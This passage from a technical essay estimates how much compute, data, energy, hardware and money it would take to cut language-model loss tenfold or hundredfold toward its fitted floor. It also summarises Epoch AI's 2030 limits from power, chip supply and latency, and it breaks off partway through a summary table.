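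The table converts these results to nats. The gap per token assumes 4.7 bytes per token, the average in the recent sample for one of the tokenisers used.

| Model and text | Loss per byte | Fitted floor per byte | Gap per token | Reducible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Base, educational pages | 0.442 | 0.411 | 0.14 | 7% |
| Kimi-K2-Base, recent pages | 0.340 | 0.317 | 0.11 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, recent pages | 0.334 | 0.317 | 0.08 | 5% |

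These gaps are close to what the scaling law suggests. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) puts the pre-training compute of Kimi K2.5, a later model in the Kimi series, at about 10²⁵ FLOP. For a compute-optimal run of that size, the two fits give gaps of 0.09 and 0.16 nats.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the floor of 0.317 is very uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that floors from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted the data about as well. They capped the range at 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss, and no model can go below the true floor. The gap between that model's loss and the floor could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.35 nats per token, and the upper figure is more than four times the central estimate. Their fit also has no separate term for training data, so part of the estimated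 floor could be loss that more text would remove.

### Compute for the three targets

Reaching the long-document target from the starting run requires a cut by a factor of about 4,800 under Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 fit, or 2,700 under the refit. The other two targets are fixed ratios, so their compute multiple depends only on κ. In each range below, the lower figure comes from the refit and the higher from the 2022 fit.

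| Target | Increase over 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in orders of magnitude | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 5.6 to 6.5 | 2 × 10³² to 1.6 × 10³³ | about 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hundredfold | 11.2 to 13.0 | 8 × 10³⁷ to 5 × 10³⁹ | about 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²¹ |
| Long-document | 19.2 to 24.0 | 8 × 10⁴⁵ to 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 10²² to 10²³ | 8 × 10²² to 2 × 10²⁷ |

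Ord gives GPT-2's training compute as 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so compute rose by 5.1 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to Grok 4. Without better algorithms, the tenfold target requires a further rise of more than 5.1 orders of magnitude, and the hundredfold target requires more than twice as many.

The two fits start less than a factor of two apart in reducible loss. At the long-document target, the compute they require differs by nearly five orders of magnitude, because the difference in κ applies to every successive cut. The figures for the distant targets indicate only rough scale, and more precise arithmetic would not make them reliable.

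### How a small shift in the floor moves the answer

If the assumed floor is lower, more of the loss counts as reducible, but fitting the same losses then implies that a given increase in compute removes a smaller fraction of it. The next table shows the effect of moving the floor of the 2022 fit up or down, with κ adjusted so that the new curve has the same loss and slope as the old one at Chinchilla's compute. The last three columns give the required increase in compute over the starting run, in orders of magnitude.

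| Floor E | κ | Gap at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Long-document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 0.127 | 0.123 | 7.9 | 15.7 | 30.3 |
| 1.68 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 6.8 | 13.6 | 25.2 |
| 1.69 | 0.154 | 0.085 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 24.0 |
| 1.70 | 0.160 | 0.078 | 6.2 | 12.5 | 22.8 |
| 1.74 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 5.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |

If the true floor is 0.01 nats (0.6%) lower than estimated, the tenfold target takes about twice as much compute and the long-document target about 17 times as much. An apparent hundredfold cut in the loss above the floor would then be a real cut of only about nine times, from 0.095 to 0.011 nats. The floors in the two published fits differ by 0.13 nats.

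Chen and colleagues also found that κ depends on the assumed floor. They trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and fitted a power law with a floor to the best loss at each compute budget. For text, κ was about 0.097 at the best-fitting floor and fell to 0.073 when they forced the floor close to zero. Even at the higher value, cutting the gap between the loss and its floor tenfold would take 19 billion times the compute, so the range from the two main fits may be too optimistic.

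However, their fit for text covers only a tenfold range of compute and ends at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They tested its predictions at five times the compute of the runs used for fitting and found errors of about 1% of the loss. At the starting run, a 1% error would be 0.018 nats, at least twice the gap that the tenfold target allows. The target also requires hundreds of thousands of times the compute of the starting run, and no one has measured loss at that scale.

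The exponent also depends on what the model has to predict. For text that accompanies images, Chen and colleagues found exponents of 0.30 and 0.38 with two different designs. At those rates, cutting the gap between the loss and its floor tenfold takes only about 2,200 or 440 times as much compute. The floor may therefore be much easier to approach on some kinds of data than on others, even with similar networks.

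The shape of the loss curve is another source of doubt. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared two descriptions of how reducible loss falls as models grow, one using a single power law and the other using the sum of two. In the second description, one power law covers errors that similar models share, and the other covers errors that vary between models because of chance in training, such as the random starting values of the parameters. The varying errors shrank more slowly in all six groups of models they studied. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the exponents for size were 0.28 for shared errors and 0.12 for varying ones.

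Both descriptions fit existing models about equally well, but their predictions differ at larger sizes, where the slower term dominates. If the remaining loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.12, cutting it another tenfold would take a model about 300 million times larger, compared with less than 1,000 times larger under the two main fits. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, also fitted their losses with a floor plus two power laws. With any such formula, an exponent measured over today's range will overstate how fast the loss falls at larger sizes.

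### Data as a separate limit

The calculations so far assume that developers can find as much text as the compute-optimal run needs. If they have only D tokens, the data term B/D^β stays the same no matter how much compute they use.

Epoch AI estimated that developers could use the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens of data by 2030. It started from about 500 trillion words of unique text on the indexed web, which it expected to grow by 50%, and added images, video and audio, which might triple the total. It then adjusted for quality, availability and several passes over the same data. Dividing the starting run's reducible loss by the data term gives the largest factor by which unlimited compute could reduce that loss.

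| Usable tokens | Loss left by the data term, 2022 fit | Largest cut, 2022 fit | Loss left by the data term, refit | Largest cut, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 trillion | 0.033 | 2.5 times | 0.0095 | 5.0 times |
| 20 quadrillion | 0.011 | 7.6 times | 0.0023 | 21 times |

On the 2022 fit, no compute budget reaches the tenfold target with the data available by 2030. On the refit, even an infinitely large model would need 2.7 quadrillion tokens to reach it, and a compute-optimal run would need about 19 quadrillion, almost all of Epoch AI's upper estimate. Even these results are optimistic, because the law describes training on more of the same kind of text, and a token of video probably teaches a model less about text than another token of text would.

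Getting close to the data limit would also take a great deal of compute. With 400 trillion tokens and the 2022 constants, bringing the loss within 10% of the limit takes a model with 900 trillion parameters and about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over 4,000 times the compute of the starting run. This would cut the reducible loss by a factor of 2.3, while the same compute with unlimited text would cut it by a factor of 3.6.

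The hundredfold target requires far more data than any of these stocks contains. Even an infinitely large model would need at least 1.5 × 10¹⁸ tokens under the refit and 2 × 10²⁰ under the 2022 fit. If eight billion people each spoke 16,000 words a day, recording all of it would yield about 6 × 10¹⁶ tokens a year, so collecting enough would take at least 24 years under the refit and 3,200 under the 2022 fit.

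### Why more text helps so slowly

Loss may fall slowly with more data because of the statistics of language itself. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* explains the data exponent with two measurable properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two words weakens with distance. The second is how quickly the next word becomes more predictable as the preceding context gets longer.

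A model can learn to use a word n positions back only if the training text is long enough to distinguish the correlation at that distance from chance. In a text of D tokens, chance fluctuations shrink as 1/√D. If the correlation fades as n^(−c), the greatest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2c)). With c = 1, for example, doubling that distance would take four times as much text. If uncertainty about the next word, given the previous n words, approaches its minimum as n^(−g), substituting the greatest usable distance for n shows that the reducible loss falls as D^(−g/(2c)).

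This formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the exponents that the same researchers measured by training two types of network on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. It assumes that a network quickly learns to use the words within its range, which the researchers expect of deep networks but not of shallow ones. If the formula also holds for the mixed text used to train large models, a similar but better design might reduce the data needed by a constant factor without changing the exponent. The evidence so far comes from small models and two collections of text.

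### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to get more from a limited stock of text is to train on it several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as training on fresh text. Further passes help less, and in the paper's fit even unlimited repetition is equivalent to at most about 16 times as much unique text. A 16-fold gain would shrink the data term by a factor of 2.2 to 2.8. Epoch AI's estimate already includes repetition, so this reduction is not additional to those in the table.

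Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, asked how low the loss can go when the amount of text is fixed but compute is unlimited. They found that making the model larger and repeating the text more often eventually raises the loss on new text, because the model memorises its training data. A penalty on large parameters about 30 times stronger than usual prevented this. The loss then fell smoothly with model size toward a limit they could estimate.

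Kim and colleagues lowered this limit further with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. With 200 million tokens of text, their best method matched what the baseline would achieve with 5.2 times as much data. Under the two scaling fits, this gain would reduce the data term by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. If it carried over to quadrillions of tokens, the upper data estimate would be enough for the tenfold target under both fits. That is a very long extrapolation, although their scaling laws predict that the gain persists as data grows.

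An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, which removes only the errors that vary from model to model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolated that, under ordinary training, these errors would make up 13% to 33% of the reducible loss at a trillion parameters, depending on the group of models. By that estimate, combining an unlimited number of such models would leave at least two thirds of the reducible loss in place. Most of the ensembles they tested also had a higher loss than a single larger model trained with the same compute.

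Epoch AI speculates that synthetic data, which is text that models generate, could substantially increase the data supply. But generating more text from the same model cannot close that model's gap to human text. Suppose a model with probabilities Q produces an endless stream of text and a second model trains on it. The second model's loss on that text is lowest when it reproduces Q, so in the limit it has the same gap to human text as the first.

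The process needs information from outside the first model. For example, a program can run generated code and keep what works, or a proof checker can reject faulty proofs. Training on the results can make a model better at programming and mathematics, and it may help the model predict human text where the next token depends on a calculation. But it provides little new evidence about how often people make a particular mistake or choose one phrase over another, and a model with the minimum loss would have to get those frequencies right too.

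### Earlier warnings about diminishing returns

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues made a similar calculation in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), before the current generation of language models. They collected results from more than 1,000 papers and estimated how much compute it would take to reach chosen error rates. They argued from statistical theory that compute must rise at least as the fourth power of the improvement. To perform k times better, a model needs about k² times as much data, and if its parameters grow in step with the data, compute grows as k⁴.

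Progress took more compute in practice. For ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, they projected that lowering the error rate from 11.5% to 1% would take about 10¹⁴ times the compute. They measured improvement relative to an error rate of zero, although some ImageNet labels are wrong, which puts the floor for measured error above zero. The two fits for language models measure improvement relative to the fitted floor, and they imply that compute grows as improvement to the power of 5.6 and 6.5.

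Ord also measures from zero. He defines accuracy as one divided by the total loss and concludes from the 2020 exponent that compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. He then notes that the later Chinchilla curve bends away from a straight line on a log-log chart, and infers that the required compute rises faster than any power of accuracy. But a floor on the loss produces the same bend. Once the floor is subtracted, the relation is a power law again, with a power much smaller than 20. Each halving of the reducible loss takes 49 to 91 times the compute, which is much less than Ord's factor of a million but still means severely diminishing returns.

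Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The Wall Confronting Large Language Models*, argue that the small exponents make it intractable to raise the reliability of these models to the standard of scientific work. They suggest that the cause lies in the networks themselves, whose ability to turn simple, bell-shaped input distributions into more complicated outputs gives them much of their power to learn but may also make large errors more common. Their conclusion about intractability follows from any exponent this small, whatever its cause. Their explanation is more speculative, and the account based on the statistics of language has the advantage that it predicted measured exponents. "Wall" is also a misleading word for a power law, because each tenfold increase in compute keeps cutting the reducible loss by about the same proportion.

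### Why long tasks do not settle the matter

A common reply to these warnings is that small improvements can matter a great deal on long tasks. *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, a short online post, considers a task with k steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability x, the whole task succeeds with probability x^k. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% therefore raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 61%.

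The post first described this benefit as exponential, and a commenter, nostalgebraist, corrected the mathematics. If x is the success rate per step, the chance of completing a task with a fixed number of steps is a polynomial in x. But the task length that a system can complete half the time grows faster than x, and is about 0.69/(1 − x) steps. Raising x from 99% to 99.9% increases that length from 69 steps to 693.

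How much compute this saves depends on how errors per step relate to loss. If they fell in proportion to the reducible loss, a tenfold longer task would need a tenfold cut in the reducible loss, which takes the full 5.6 to 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. The post instead assumes that accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, which cannot continue as accuracy approaches 100%. Still, the errors that matter could fall faster than the average loss, since much of that loss may come from wording choices that don't affect whether a task succeeds. Real systems can also notice a mistake and go back, which the simple model leaves out.

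The reply is a good reason to think that further scaling could pay for itself. Ord accepts a version of it, since he allows that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. But those returns depend on usefulness, and a model can be useful without the near-perfect prediction that an argument from optimality requires. At the tenfold target, a model might work reliably for days, yet an ideal judge would need only about 210 to 370 tokens to tell its text from real text.

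## Converting compute into energy, chips, money and time

Reaching the tenfold target takes 2 × 10³² to 1.6 × 10³³ FLOP. Converting this into chips, electricity, dollars and years lets us compare it with what already exists and judge whether the training run is merely expensive or infeasible. The arithmetic is simple, and most mistakes come from the inputs.

### The four conversions

The conversions use three properties of the hardware. Peak speed, F, is the number of FLOP a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation, u, is the share of that speed that a training run turns into useful model computation. Power, W, is the electricity that the whole facility draws for each chip, in watts, including cooling and networking. For a run of C FLOP:

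1. Chip-years = C / (F × u × 31.6 million), where 31.6 million is the number of seconds in a year. Multiplying by 8,766 gives chip-hours.
2. Energy in joules = C / (FLOP per joule), where FLOP per joule = F × u / W. One terawatt-hour (TWh) is 3.6 × 10¹⁵ joules.
3. Money = chip-hours × rental price per hour. For a developer that owns its chips, the hourly price is the purchase price divided by the hours the chip will last, plus the cost of an hour's electricity.
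4. Time in years = chip-years / number of chips available.

Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Lu's version of the formula divides the FLOP the model requires by the elapsed time and by the manufacturer's peak speed, so the result depends on which peak speed the manufacturer quotes.

### Inputs for late 2026

The H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, is the usual unit for measuring AI hardware. Epoch AI puts its peak speed at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ with less precise 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers, so the higher speed suits calculations about future training runs.

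The same database converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real performance can differ from these specifications, so the unit is approximate.

Epoch AI assumes 40% utilisation in its projections. This may be optimistic for very large runs, since Epoch AI also notes that utilisation gets worse as runs grow. It may also be optimistic for 8-bit training, which doubles the speed of the arithmetic without speeding up the connections between chips.

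An H100 is designed to draw up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.96 to include the rest of the server and the network, and by 1.2 to include cooling and power distribution, which gives about 1,700 watts. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, the H100 therefore performs about 4.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule.

Newer chips need less power for the same work. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that this supported about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,100 watts each. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases the conversion on the power of the computing equipment, so this figure may exclude cooling, which would raise it to about 1,300 watts.

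Rental prices have been less predictable. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows one-year H100 contracts falling from $2.70–3.40 an hour in early 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that prices then rose almost 40%, to $2.35, by March 2026 as demand exceeded supply.

In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A price of $3 lies between the two.

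Renting a newer chip can cost more for the same work. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported September rental prices of $3.28 for an H100 and $6.75 for a B200, from Nvidia's next generation of chips. At those prices, a B200 saved money only if it did more than 2.06 times as much work per hour as an H100.

Owning chips costs less per hour than renting them. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its chip database, found public list prices of about $35,000 per H100 for complete servers and estimates that a chip is likely to last three to six years. Over that lifespan, the hardware costs $0.67 to $1.33 an hour. Electricity adds about $0.15 at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Epoch AI gives for data centres. The total is $0.80 to $1.50 an hour if the chip is never idle. The rental price also has to cover buildings, staff, interest, idle time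 and profit, and in 2026 it is raised further by a shortage.

| Input | Value for an H100 |
|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| Utilisation | 40% |
| Power, whole facility | 1,700 watts |
| Useful work in a year, 8-bit | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Rental price | $3 an hour |
| Cost to an owner, hardware and power only | $0.80 to $1.50 an hour |

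### A check on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released the language model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for its training are detailed enough to test the formulas. The run used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, with an installed capacity of 27 megawatts. It used 16-bit numbers, so the relevant peak speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip.

At 40% utilisation, 16,000 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second. At this rate, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP take 6.25 million seconds, or 72 days, which matches the reported duration. At 1,700 watts each, the chips draw 27 megawatts, which also matches the reported power.

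At 27 megawatts for 72 days, the run would have used about 47 gigawatt-hours. It probably used somewhat less, because 27 megawatts is the installation's capacity, not its average draw. The run took about 28 million chip-hours. Renting them at $3 an hour would cost about $83 million, while an owner would pay $22 million to $41 million for hardware and power. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or smaller test runs.

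All the figures for this run come from Epoch AI, which also calculated the 1,700 watts from hardware specifications. The check therefore shows that the formulas and inputs are consistent, but it does not independently measure how efficient the training was.

### What four training runs would take

The next table applies the formulas to four runs. Epoch AI expects the smallest, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, to be feasible by 2030. Runs of 2 × 10³² and 2 × 10³³ FLOP roughly span the compute range for the tenfold target, and 10³⁸ FLOP is near the lower end of the range for the hundredfold target.

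All rows assume 40% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, and the rental rows assume $3 per H100-hour. The table uses $110 trillion a year for world output, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that $1 trillion of annual spending is almost 1% of world output. It uses a rounded 30,000 TWh a year for world electricity, about seven times US generation.

| | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2 × 10³³ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP |
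|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-years | 7.9 million | 7.9 billion | 79 billion | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Time on all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 5 months | 400 years | 4,000 years | 200 million years |
| Rent | $210 billion | $210 trillion | $2.1 quadrillion | $10²⁰ |
| Rent in years of world output | 0.002 | 1.9 | 19 | 950,000 |
| Electricity with H100s | 120 TWh | 120,000 TWh | 1.2 million TWh | 6 × 10¹⁰ TWh |
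| Electricity at assumed 2030 efficiency | 36 TWh | 36,000 TWh | 360,000 TWh | 2 × 10¹⁰ TWh |
| Years of world electricity at 2030 efficiency | 0.001 | 1.2 | 12 | 600,000 |

The row for all AI chips uses Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Probably only about 16 million of these were in operation, because installation takes time, so the durations would be about a quarter longer. The row also treats the chips as one machine, although their owners have spread them around the world and use them for many other purposes.

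A single developer has far fewer chips. Epoch AI expects several data centres to reach about a million H100-equivalents each in late 2026. One such site could repeat the starting run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week but would need eight years for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI doubts that developers will train a model for more than a year, because a long run cannot easily adopt algorithms invented after it starts.

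Fixing the duration and solving for the number of chips is therefore more useful for planning. A developer would need 16 million H100s to complete 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months.

The 36 TWh for the smallest run comes from Epoch AI's example of a campus that draws 5 GW for 300 days. That energy is 0.9% of the electricity that the United States generated in 2023. The example implies an efficiency of about 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, or 3.3 times that of the H100.

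The dollar figures for larger runs indicate only their scale, because nobody could rent that much hardware. A run of 2 × 10³² FLOP would need about 70 trillion chip-hours, and all the chips sold by the end of 2025 supply only about 175 billion a year. Meeting that demand would require new factories and power stations, and current rental prices are a poor guide to what those would cost. Even without the rental markup, at an owner's cost of $0.80 to $1.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost between half and nearly all of a year's world output.

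### Errors in the inputs

Published estimates of this kind should state the number format, because using the 8-bit speed instead of the 16-bit speed changes the result by a factor of two. At 40% utilisation, the 20 million H100-equivalents would deliver about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year of 8-bit training, or 2.5 × 10²⁹ in a year of 16-bit training. At $2 per H100-hour, the tenfold target costs 1.3 to 10 years of world economic output at the 8-bit speed and 2.5 to 20 years at the 16-bit speed.

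The Llama run can help an analyst detect this mistake. Dividing its useful FLOP per second by the chips' 8-bit peak gives a utilisation of 20% instead of 40%. An analyst who then applied this 20% to a 16-bit peak would overestimate the time and cost of another 16-bit run by a factor of two.

At 40% utilisation, using peak speed instead of achieved speed makes a run look 2.5 times faster and cheaper than it is. At peak speed, Meta's chips would have finished in 29 days. Calculating the utilisation implied by the claimed compute, chip count and duration can reveal this error. If the result is close to 100%, the estimate probably used peak speed. If it is above 100%, at least one of the inputs is wrong.

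A similar mistake is to count the power drawn by the chips but not by the rest of the data centre. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW. Dividing that by 15 million H100 equivalents gives about 670 watts each, slightly less than an H100 draws on its own. The database behind the report adds up the chips' rated power, and Epoch AI says that a data centre typically draws about twice as much. Including this overhead gives about 1,300 watts per H100 equivalent, close to the higher estimate from OpenAI's capacity.

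A longer run needs less power but saves no energy, because it spreads the same work over more days. Epoch AI estimates that a run in 2030 could need 24 times less power than a scaled-up Llama run, combining a factor of four for better hardware, two for 8-bit arithmetic and three for a longer run. Only the first two factors, which multiply to eight, reduce the energy used. The Llama run used 47 GWh, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Multiplying 47 GWh by 5,000 and dividing by eight gives 29 TWh, reasonably close to the 36 TWh from the campus example.

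### The price of a cluster and the cost of a run

Epoch AI estimates that buying the hardware for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would cost about $200 billion. That would buy 30 million H100-equivalents, enough to finish the run in three months. Allowing six months would halve both the number of chips needed and the cost of buying them.

Spreading the same amount of compute over a longer run requires fewer chips, which lowers the purchase price of the cluster but leaves the cost of the chip-hours unchanged.

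After three months the developer still owns the chips and can use them for other work. If the chips last four years, this run uses up one sixteenth of their life, worth about $12.5 billion. The 36 TWh of electricity would add about $3 billion at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The run would then cost about $16 billion, excluding buildings, staff and interest.

The $210 billion of rent in the table is close to the purchase price of the 2030 cluster only by coincidence, so the match is not evidence for either figure. The rent is for H100s at the market price of late 2026. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that by 2030 the computing speed of an H100 will cost about $6,700 to buy, compared with about $35,000 for an H100 in a server.

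Electricity will probably become a larger part of the cost. Epoch AI projects that a dollar spent on chips in 2030 will buy eight times as much computing speed as before, while each unit of speed will need a quarter of the power. Each dollar of hardware will then need twice as much power, so Epoch AI expects the cost of powering a large run to rise from about 20% to about 40% of the cost of its chips.

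### Efficiency in a distant year

Holding energy efficiency at today's level is reasonable for a run next year but badly wrong for one in 2046. Epoch AI found that energy efficiency has improved by 40% a year among leading AI chips and by 26% a year among a broader set. Over 20 years, these rates would reduce the energy needed for a given run by factors of about 840 and 100, respectively. Any estimate for a distant run therefore needs both a date and an assumed rate of improvement.

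Lu gives a formula for the compute that a constant supply of power accumulates as efficiency rises. If the first year delivers C₀ and efficiency grows continuously at rate g, the total after t further years is

C(t) = C₀ × [1 + (e^(gt) − 1)/g].

Suppose a developer has enough power for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the first year. If efficiency stays fixed, accumulating 2 × 10³² FLOP would take 1,000 years. If efficiency grows by 40% a year (g = 0.336), the total reaches 2 × 10³² FLOP after a further 17 years. At 26% a year, it takes about 24 years. The developer would have to keep replacing its chips with the latest ones, and the formula doesn't include that cost.

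Prices need a similar correction. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the same compute would be about 14 times cheaper after a decade, and the $210 trillion of rent for 2 × 10³² FLOP would fall to about $15 trillion. But better chips do not guarantee lower rents in the short term. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that H100 rents rose 35% during 2026, even though newer chips were on sale.

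These trends cannot continue indefinitely. Growth of 40% a year would multiply efficiency by 20 million in fifty years, but physics limits how much computation a chip can do per joule. Calculations for training runs far in the future should therefore cap efficiency at that limit.

The conversion should also count each improvement only once. Lu defines compute as the work of a reference model in which every parameter takes part in every step, and treats savings from lower precision or from using only part of the network as gains in efficiency. This is consistent, but if an analyst has already used such a saving to raise the FLOP per joule, counting it again as a better algorithm would underestimate the energy the run needs.

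## How large a training run could be by 2030

The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run in the cost estimates above comes from a projection Epoch AI published in August 2024. Training compute for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of growth at that rate, starting from Llama 3.1 405B, would lead to a run of roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

Epoch AI asked whether this growth was technically possible and left open whether anyone would pay for it. It examined electric power, chip production, data and latency, the delay that arises because some training steps have to wait for others. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months. Each of its ranges is an 80% interval.

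### Power

A training cluster draws power continuously for months, so the supply a developer can secure limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI expected a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to need about 6 GW. That is only about 1% of the 477 GW the United States generated on average in 2023, but delivering it to one place is hard, since even a large aluminium smelter takes only about 1 GW.

Epoch AI assumed that a single campus could draw 1 to 5 GW by 2030, all of it available to one developer. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania, and the press had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were considering a site of up to 5 GW. This supply allows runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A 5 GW campus reaches only 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP if the run lasts 100 days instead of 300.

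A developer can get more power by spreading a run over several data centres. To estimate how much, Epoch AI started from about 40 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives 90 GW by 2030. Web services, cloud storage and other ordinary uses would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most AI chips might have a third of that 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, which could then use about 8 GW.

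Because AI gets whatever capacity the other uses leave over, a small change in the growth rate of total capacity has a large effect on the power available to AI. At 30% a year, the highest rate Epoch AI considered achievable, total capacity would be about 190 GW and AI would have around 130 GW instead of 30 GW. One developer could therefore have from 2 to 45 GW, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

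New power stations could raise these figures. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. But a transmission line takes about ten years, the average wait for a grid connection had reached five years, and a new transformer can take two. Epoch AI therefore assumed no more power than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting.

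### Chips

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor, limit chip production more than silicon does. Nvidia's expected output of two million H100s in 2024 needed about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them. Based on plans to expand memory and packaging production, Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year.

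Epoch AI then estimated how much of the world's chip stock one run could use. A single developer might own 10% to 40% of the stock, and Epoch AI assumed that 80% of a developer's chips could go to training. Training gets that share if training compute grows fourfold each year and the developer uses as much compute to run last year's models as it used to train them.

With these assumptions, a developer could devote about 100 million H100-equivalents to one run and reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The interval runs from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If TSMC used all its most advanced production for AI chips, the limit would rise to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

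### Latency

More power and more chips let a developer do more calculations at once. They don't help with calculations that have to happen in sequence.

Developers divide the training data into batches, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters after each one. The next batch can't start until that adjustment is done. Within a batch, the data pass through the network's layers in sequence. A run therefore takes at least the minimum time per layer multiplied by the number of layers and the number of batches. Epoch AI estimated all three quantities.

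1. Time per layer. Each layer involves four matrix multiplications in a row. The calculation goes through every layer twice, forward to make predictions and backward to work out the adjustments, so there are eight multiplications. Each takes at least 4.5 microseconds on the chip, plus 9.2 microseconds for chips in the same server to exchange results. Eight times 13.7 microseconds is about 110 microseconds.
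2. Layers. Larger models have more of them. Epoch AI used 0.088 × N^0.27 for a model with N parameters, which grows a little more slowly than the cube root of N.
3. Batches. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the model trains on 20N tokens. With 60 million tokens per batch, a figure rumoured for GPT-4, this makes 20N/60,000,000 batches.
4. The largest model. Rounding the time per layer up to 120 microseconds and allowing nine months, the formula gives a maximum of about 670 trillion parameters. Such a model has about 890 layers, so each batch takes at least 0.107 seconds. Its 13.4 quadrillion tokens fill 223 million batches, and together they take 24 million seconds, or nine months. The run uses between 5 × 10³¹ and 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

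A cluster of this size also has to split each multiplication across several servers, and messages between servers take longer than messages within one. In Epoch AI's example with 300 million H100s, 16 groups of chips have to combine their results after every multiplication. The time per layer rises to 400 microseconds, and the largest possible run falls to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point called the critical batch size. Each batch provides an estimate of how the parameters should change, and beyond the critical size, adding more tokens improves that estimate very little. Epoch AI cites a conjecture that the critical batch size grows in inverse proportion to the reducible loss, so that better models can use larger batches. On that assumption, Epoch AI put the latency limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. Connecting servers more directly, or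 putting more chips in each server, would raise that limit.

Latency hardly affects a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but it becomes a serious constraint near the tenfold target. At 400 microseconds per layer and 60 million tokens per batch, a run of 2 × 10³² FLOP would take almost six years no matter how many chips the developer owned.

### The limits together

| Constraint | Supply available to one run | Share assumed for one developer | Largest run (FLOP) |
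|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | The whole campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
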